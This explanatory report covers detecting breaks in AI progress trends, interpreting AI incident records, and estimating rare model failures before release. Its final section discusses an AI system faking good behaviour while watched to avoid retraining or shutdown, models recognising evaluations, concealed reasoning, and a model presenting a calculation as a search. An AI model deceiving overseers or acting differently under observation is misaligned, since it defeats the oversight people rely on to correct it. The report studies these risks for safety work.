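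They then compared the compute multiplier with each model's ECI score. If all abilities sped up equally, both measures would rise faster, but the relation between them would not change. A break in the relation therefore means that skill at planning research has begun to rise faster than general ability. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 points after it.

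The scan put the break at GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, with a sup-F of 14.5. The single line explained 85% of the variation and the two lines explained 95%. With 17 models, the formula gives ((0.15 − 0.05) / 2) / (0.05 / 13), or 13, which matches the published 14.5 apart from rounding. Of the artificial series, 0.3% had a sup-F that high (p = 0.003). If Jaffe and Sherburn had named GPT-5.2 in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.0005.

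The correction for searching made more difference to their other measure, which compares the quality of the final result with the expert's and ignores how quickly the model got there. Its sup-F against release date was 7.2. If the break date had been fixed in advance, that would give a p-value of about 0.008, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence. After the correction, the p-value was 0.12. The experiments therefore show a clear break in how efficiently models reach a given score, but not in how good their final results are.

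Six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2, and the other eleven are GPT-5.2 and later models. The first six are spread over two and a half years, so the pace before the break is poorly known. Measured by release date, the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months in that period, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 54 months.

The date of the break is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled their tasks and runs, the scan against release date placed the break at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. The finding that a break occurred was more robust. The break remained significant in at least 91% of cases under every variation they tried except leaving out the two newest models, where the figure was 82%.

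Nobody could have found this break quickly. The scan required at least three models on each side of the break, so it could not have chosen GPT-5.2 until two more models had come out. The first three models of the new period had compute multipliers of 0.28, 0.40 and 0.21, compared with 0.12 for the last model before it. These values look more like a single jump than the start of a steeper slope. The paper appeared in October 2026, ten months after the break.

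### Running sums of forecast errors

A Chow scan looks back over a finished series. To watch a trend as new data arrive, a forecaster can keep a running sum of the errors, a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954. After each new result, the forecaster updates the sum:

new sum = old sum + latest error − 0.5, or 0 if this is negative

The error is the actual result minus the forecast, divided by the typical size of past errors. Subtracting 0.5 from each error keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum. Suppose eight errors in a row are 0.3, −0.8, 0.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.8, 0.6 and 1.7. The sum goes 0, 0, 0.1, 1.0, 1.8, 3.1, 3.2, 4.4. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at the eighth result, although every error was less than twice the typical size. To catch a slowdown, the forecaster keeps a second sum with the signs reversed.

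The choice of threshold determines both the delay and the number of false alarms. The table uses a standard approximation for normally distributed errors, and assumes that after the break every forecast is too low by one typical error on average:

| Threshold | Average number of forecasts before a false alarm | Average number of forecasts needed to detect the break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.6 |
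| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |

Each increase in the threshold adds about two forecasts of delay and cuts the rate of false alarms to roughly a third. With one forecast a month, the lowest threshold would detect the break within three months but raise a false alarm about once a year. The highest would take eight months and raise a false alarm about once every 28 years. A change in slope takes longer to detect than the table shows, because the first forecast errors after it are small.

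Running sums also work on past data, but the results can be hard to interpret. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) measured how much of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks a single common factor could explain. This share peaked in early 2024 and then fell, and the running sum indicated a break (p = 0.004). The p-value came from shuffling the order of the data 10,000 times. The paper acknowledges that shuffling destroys a gradual trend as well as a sudden break, so a slow decline could have produced the same result. Consecutive values in the series also shared nearly all their data.

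The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi devised a related test that bears directly on track records. It asks whether a method's forecasts have become worse than its past fit led people to expect. For each new forecast, the forecaster calculates a "surprise loss":

surprise loss = squared error of the new forecast − average squared error in the data used for the fit

If the average surprise loss is clearly above zero, the forecast has broken down. Suppose a trend line has an average squared error of 4 in the old data and 9 over its next eight forecasts. The average surprise loss is then 9 − 4 = 5. If the eight surprise losses have a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of their average is 6 / √8, or about 2.1. The average is therefore about 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level.

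This test also detects a break in volatility. It can't identify what changed, and a method that fitted the old data too closely will fail it even if no break has occurred.

### A detector with an explicit hazard

The threshold of a running sum contains a hidden judgement about how common breaks are. Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) makes this judgement explicit. Their method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. It keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all each time a new figure arrives:

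1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new figure is, given only the data since that supposed break.
2. Multiply this by the previous probability of that run length.
3. Multiply by 1 − H for the case where the regime continues, and by H for the case where a new one begins. H is the hazard.
4. Divide all the results by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the simplest version, the hazard is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average length of a regime. As *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes, a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive. With this method, the forecaster needs only a rough idea of the values a new regime might have, whereas Hamilton's filter chooses between states with known growth rates.

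Suppose the best models have long gained an average of 4 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 2. If a break occurs, the new average could be higher or lower, and we describe our uncertainty about it with a normal distribution centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The models then gain 8 points in each of the next four quarters:

| Quarters with a gain of 8 points | Probability of a break, hazard 5% a quarter | Probability of a break, hazard 1% a quarter |
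|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 82% | 46% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% |

The first good quarter is weak evidence, because the old regime sometimes produces such gains by chance. If the next quarter had brought the usual 4 points, the probability in the middle column would have fallen from 11% to 7%. After several fast quarters, the assumed hazard matters less. Someone who thinks breaks are five times rarer reaches about the same conclusion one quarter later.

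Nobody knows the right hazard for AI progress, so a forecaster should show results for several values, as in the table. This is more honest than choosing a threshold, which implies a hazard without stating it. But a quarter can be a long time when the decision is whether to release a model or tighten its safeguards.

### What an alarm is worth

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested how well their own method detects a speed-up. They created artificial models whose ability rose steadily until a set date and then faster. They gave each model a random quarter of 30 artificial benchmarks, fitted the ability scale to the scores, and estimated where the slope changed. They counted a detection if the new slope exceeded the old one by more than a set ratio.

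With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on data with no speed-up. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They call the method "fairly ad hoc" and recommend it only for deciding when to investigate further.

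Bayes's rule shows how much such an alarm should change someone's mind. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that progress has recently doubled in speed. The paper gives no overall detection rate, so assume that the method catches 90% of real speed-ups. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 contain a speed-up and 90 of these set off the alarm. The other 900 cases produce 342 false alarms. Only 90 of the 432 alarms are real, or 21%. Other assumptions give different results:

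| Assumed detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a speed-up after an alarm | Probability of a speed-up after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 54% | 16% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 38% | 13% | 8.2% |

If the method catches 90% of real speed-ups, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence than an alarm. It cuts the odds of a speed-up to about a sixth of their previous value, while an alarm slightly more than doubles them. But this reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumed detection rate. If the method catches only half of real speed-ups, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability from 10% to 8.2%. Nor is it evidence against a speed-up that began last month, since even a good detector needs two or three months to catch one.

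Repeating the test every month adds less information than running independent tests would, because each run reuses nearly all the data from the previous one. A false alarm in March will therefore often still be there in April.

### Why detection is slower in practice

A delay of two to three months is optimistic, as the real speed-up of 2024 shows. METR's original March 2025 paper said time horizons might have begun to double every three to five months. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, this estimate rested on only six data points. METR's update in January 2026 gave firmer evidence, more than a year after the break.

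Detection is slow partly because few models are informative. Ho and colleagues simulated between 40 and 120 models a year, which is realistic for all releases, but their method focuses on models that were the best at the time, and there are far fewer of those. Testing also takes at least one to two weeks per model in most cases, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR does not have the capacity to test every model. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon.

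The best models also became too capable for METR's existing tasks, which it warned in May 2026 were unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023, that range covers almost a year of progress. If the pace doubled, the true time horizon would take about six months to exceed the old trend by as much as the interval's upper end exceeds its middle. A single measurement this imprecise can't reveal a recent break unless the break is very large.

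Saturation also makes the results more sensitive to how they are analyzed. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. A 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress at the same pace. Anyone who compared old figures for earlier models with corrected figures for new ones could have mistaken the correction for a slowdown.

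A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be easier to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for AI models. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model family that improved at a constant rate would appear to speed up as its time horizon entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down as it left.

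The best models crossed this stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and April 2025, when o3 reached 94 minutes. Some of the growth in that period may be an artefact of the scale. The scale can't explain the whole speed-up, since growth stayed fast after models passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they recommend showing the relation between time and difficulty alongside it.

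Some measurement errors don't matter for detecting a break. If METR had overestimated every time horizon by half, the whole line would be too high but its slope would be correct. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with the length of the task would matter. For example, METR might have recruited more skilled people to complete the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

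Replacing the tasks solves the problem of saturation, but the series then combines results from two different sets of tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured, partly because some older ones were no longer available. Its November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. A change of slope near such a switch may come from the models or from the new tasks. The best way to tell is to test several models on both sets, which becomes harder each time a developer withdraws an old model.

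Outsiders face a further delay because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. A public chart can't show a break until a model from the new regime comes out. If AI begins to speed up its own development, its developers will therefore have the best chance of detecting the change early.

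## What does a low and steady rate of AI incidents show?

A low incident rate puts an upper bound on how often an AI system is failing, but only while the system, its users, their tasks and its attackers stay as they were when people collected the data. Even then, the bound is looser than it may seem. In autumn 2026, cyberattacks rose sharply after months in which officials had seen little sign of a rise.

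### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n uses without a failure, and let p be the chance of failure in each use. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make the record very unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

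p ≈ 3 / n

According to the rule of three, after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. For 1,000 uses, that is 3 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. It works well when n is above 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

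The bound matters more for AI than for surgery because people use AI systems so often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models answer billions a day.

| Uses without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
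| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 a day |

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash, so by the rule of three their death rate could have been up to 200 times that of human drivers.

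Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers on that measure. A track record can therefore establish how common minor incidents are long before it shows much about serious ones.

The bound is a worst case, and treating it as the expected failure rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. Suppose an agent has done 1,000 jobs without a failure, and a company considers replacing it with one known to fail in 0.2% of jobs. The bound for the old agent is 0.3%, which makes the replacement look better. But under Laplace's rule the old agent's expected failure rate is about 0.1%, so the company would do better to keep it.

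### Even odds of another run as long

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far failure-free testing can support trust in software that must almost never fail. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, about which the observer starts with almost no information. This gives the same result as Lindy's law: after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. Civil aircraft have a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To establish a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure from testing alone, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

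Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and that knowledge can affect their confidence more than the test does. Suppose they already think the software is as likely as not to run for a million hours without failing. In the simplest version of the model, a successful test of 1,000 hours raises that figure to 1,001,000. Almost all of their confidence was there before the test, so anyone checking their claim should ask what that earlier confidence was based on.

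A developer's good record with earlier products may give some confidence in a new one, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this evidence is weak. By Laplace's rule, a developer whose last ten products all met their safety target has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it with the next. A 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far too high for a system that could cause a disaster, and the calculation assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones.

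Some software is very reliable. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable the switches were by watching very many copies in operation, and could not have established it by testing beforehand.

### Counts, rates and missing reports

When use is growing, a steady rate of incidents means that the number of incidents is rising. A grave incident can therefore occur for the first time even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose one use in 100 million causes serious harm. In a year with 50 million uses, the chance of no such incident is 61%. If use grows tenfold the next year, the chance of at least one is over 99%. The first grave incident would then result from greater use at the same risk per use, though it would look like a structural break.

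Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing a single copy would almost never reveal such a fault, but with a million copies running, it would cause about 200 errors a year.

Incident counts also leave out unreported failures. If only a share r of failures is reported, the upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a reported failure becomes 3 / (r × n). After a million such uses, the bound is 6 in a million if half of all failures are reported, and 30 in a million if one in ten is.

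Even well-established reporting systems miss many incidents. Kalra and Paddock give US rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and cite estimates of 103 and 382 for the true rates. Police and insurers have strong reasons to record car crashes, but public databases of AI incidents depend largely on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they presumably miss a larger share. They are also especially likely to miss some kinds of harm, such as a subtle error in a report that nobody checks.

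The share of incidents that people report can change too. A new legal duty to report would raise the count without any increase in harm. A company that cut its monitoring staff would see its recorded incident rate fall while the true rate stayed the same or rose.

### When the count restarts

The rule of three assumes that every use has the same chance of failure and that uses are independent. Attackers violate both assumptions because they search for a request that makes the system fail and then repeat it. A million uses without an incident by ordinary customers, who aren't trying to make the system fail, are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a determined attacker.

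The count for each kind of task starts when the system first receives that task. Suppose an agent has done a million jobs without a failure, and 1,000 of them involved payments. The bound for payments is 3 in 1,000. If the company then lets the agent delete records for the first time, the rule gives no bound for deletions, because the agent hasn't done any. Its success at other work may still be some reason for confidence, but how much depends on a judgement about how similar the tasks are.

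Changing a system also makes part of its track record less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the old one. They see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the software for a long time again. A new AI model is a much larger change than a repair, although it may share training methods, safeguards and staff with its predecessor.

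A rough way to allow for this is to count each use of the old model as a fraction of a use of the new one. Suppose the old model had 10 million uses without a failure and the new one has had 100,000:

| Weight given to each old use | Equivalent uses of the new model | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 million | 0.3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.01 | 200,000 | 15 in a million |
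| 0 | 100,000 | 30 in a million |

The choice of weight alone changes the bound by a factor of 100. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed, so there was no objective way to choose the weight.

The calculation is still useful as a best case. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineering mailing list discussion, accepts that it is normally wrong to assume that conditions stay the same. But if a company lacks the evidence for its safety claim even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

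### Data breaches in Japan

Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily averages are:

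| Period | Reports | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | under 200 a month | under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Reports had begun to increase before October. They passed 200 a month in July and kept rising, and September's rate was three times the previous year's average. But the commission had never released preliminary figures before these, so outsiders could not have followed the rise as it happened. The figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

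One attack can lead to many reports, because many companies use the same suppliers. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that counted fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer, and 52 in November. One of the November attacks, on the provider Plaid, exposed data from about 2,200 companies. If each of those companies filed its own report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. A few successful attacks on suppliers could account for much of a jump like October's. The October figure is strong evidence that many more companies lost data, but weaker evidence that attacks became five times as frequent.

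The role of AI is also uncertain. Nippon.com reports that AI tools are thought to have helped in many of the breaches, but gives no number. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the Japanese language had protected companies from foreign attackers until AI could write it well. If so, part of the increase comes from the one-time loss of a protection that English-speaking countries never had. Publicity about the first breaches may also have led other companies to look for intruders and find some who had been there for months.

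### A rise that officials noticed late

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then began fixing security flaws at record rates, a sign that AI was making flaws easier to find. But on 22 September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

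Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. So the rise had probably begun while officials still saw none. Victims need time to discover an attack, and investigators need time to work out that AI was involved, so the most recent weeks of an incident record are the least complete.

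The two statements may not conflict, because attacks that use AI could increase while the total number stays about the same. The agency published no figures that would settle this. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no new abilities. They had combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made attacks faster and less costly. A company whose own systems had not changed could therefore face a higher risk than its record of few incidents suggested.

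### A test network that stopped resisting

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into a well-designed system with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares three OpenAI models on this network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer".

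The network was new, so it had no long record of resisting attack. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol failed a dozen times, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt would still be 22%, and those failures would set no bound for its successors.

An all-or-nothing result also hides partial progress, as with the ten-step problems discussed under scaling laws. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps on its earlier, easier network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the next best model averaged 16 steps but never finished. Counting only completed attacks would have given that second model a score of zero. Graded tests also show a smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra than the Zero Energy results do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of multi-stage attacks rose from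 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

The result is evidence of what the models can do, not of how often incidents happen. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack.

The cases of Britain, Japan and Zero Energy attracted attention because a calm period ended, so they can't show how often that happens. But they show that useful warnings can come from outside an incident record. The rate at which software makers fixed flaws and the number of steps models completed both changed before the incident figures or the final test results did.

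### Estimating rare failures before release

Developers would like to know how often a model will fail before millions of people use it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn from queries that have not yet caused a failure. A model's answers vary, so a query that it answers safely today may produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method tries to predict how high those will be in a much larger set:

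1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set, for example 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query among 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest among 1,000 has one in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues in the same way:

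| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A developer who saw no harmful answers among the first 1,000 queries would have had no sign of this from the incident count.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this test, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. Many of those concerned extremely small probabilities, where even a large error makes little practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler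 method.

These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while real use can be millions of times larger than a test. The method also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications. The method therefore helps predict tail events within a regime but cannot anticipate a change of regime.

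More recent methods make rare failures easier to observe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a less safe version of a model, samples answers from it, and corrects for the change. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each harmful one. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original is 0.05 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. But the estimate applies to one query at a time, so developers still need to know which queries people will send.

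### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) approached that problem with real conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an existing model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write its own. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

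OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error in the simulation's predicted rates as a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, can be compared with the simulation only on forbidden content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the standard tests in 54%.

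For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had barely changed, so the naive forecast was hard to beat in those categories. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer who compared the two methods over a run of similar models could therefore conclude that the simulation wasn't worth the effort, just before a release that changed the rates enough for it to be useful.

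The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and the real environment. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

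They also found that the typical rate varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next. Adjustments during the release, such as changes to the model's instructions, may explain some of this. A stable average over several months can hide large changes from week to week.

The simulation can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this limitation as a reason to develop methods for rare events. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but note that even this would miss dangers that arise only from abilities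 the old model lacked.

### Good behaviour under observation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system's good behaviour may reveal little about its aims. Suppose a system has aims that its developers would reject, and understands that they can retrain it or switch it off. It then has a reason to behave well for as long as they have that power, because misbehaving would end its chance to pursue its aims later. A system with good aims would also behave well, so good behaviour while the system is weak or watched would be about equally likely in both cases. By Bayes's rule, it would not change the odds between them. A longer record would not help, just as twenty years of low hazard cannot distinguish a hazard that will stay low from one that is about to jump.

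Bostrom's argument depends on the system being very good at pretending. Suppose we start with a 5% probability that a system is pretending to have good aims, and that such a system would give itself away on average once in 10,000 uses. It would have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 uses without a slip, so a clean record lowers the probability that the system is pretending from 5% to 1.9%. If it would slip only once in 10 million uses, the same record leaves the probability at almost exactly 5%. Nobody knows the real rate of slips, and it should fall as systems become more capable. The argument is therefore stronger for future systems than for present ones, and a clean record from today's models is a poor guide to how much evidence a clean record will provide later.

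The argument also doesn't show that any particular system has bad aims. The likelihood of bad aims depends partly on how developers train the system, and evidence about training can change the estimate when evidence about behaviour can't. Developers know what they rewarded, and they can train several versions differently and compare their behaviour. They can also deliberately give a system a hidden aim and check whether their tests find it.

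Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, offers another kind of evidence. A system that behaves well only when watched must somehow tell when it is being watched, and researchers may be able to detect this inside the model even if its answers look the same. Current tools can examine only part of what happens inside a large model, so finding nothing is weak reassurance.

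Varied tests can help as well, but only if the system can't easily tell that they are tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from standard tests, and mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as questions written like exam problems. Needham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*.

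A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. In tests designed to reveal bad aims or cheating, 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2's samples included written reasoning about how it was being overseen, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. An automated monitor also judged that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated use. Good results on these tests are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than they appear.

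Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model an opportunity that only a system with bad aims would take, so good behaviour in them does little to answer Bostrom's argument. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intentions. If that happened, the measured rate of deception could fall while the true rate rose.

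## How should forecasts allow for breaks they cannot foresee?

A forecaster who can't tell when a trend will break should usually keep the trend as the central forecast and widen the range around it. Many official projections of solar power and birth rates instead put the expected break into the central forecast, predicting a levelling-off that did not come for years.

### Plateaus that came late

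The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments and publishes a yearly energy outlook. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, its main scenario projected that the world would keep installing about as much solar power each year as it just had. When actual installations grew, the agency raised its starting point but still projected flat installations from there. The 2018 outlook was lower still, projecting 90 gigawatts (GW) a year for 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 634 GW in 2025.

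The IEA was much better at forecasting total energy demand. A study of all its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate. Population forecasts show the same contrast. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) finds that most UN projections of world population since 1968 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates, partly because errors for different regions cancelled out. For Europe, the UN projected too many children and too few old people. A good record on a total can therefore hide a poor record on the part that is changing fastest.

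Falling birth rates were especially hard to forecast. In Finland, fertility (the number of children a woman would have at current birth rates) fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019. Do the Math's *Whiff After Whiff* (2024) shows that UN projections from 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 all had it recovering. The blog mostly covers countries with the steepest falls, which makes the UN's record look worse than it was. One reader replied that in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated, fertility had fallen less than the UN expected.

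South Korea's statisticians made both kinds of mistake. An old official projection put fertility in 2022 at 1.37 children per woman, or 1.00 in the pessimistic variant, but the actual figure was 0.78, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*. In 2021 the statisticians forecast a low of 0.70 in 2024, followed by a recovery. The Japan Times (2023) reported that they had dropped this forecast and expected a fall to 0.65 in 2025. But fertility had already reached its low of 0.72 in 2023, only one year earlier and 0.02 higher than in the forecast they dropped. It rose to 0.75 in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

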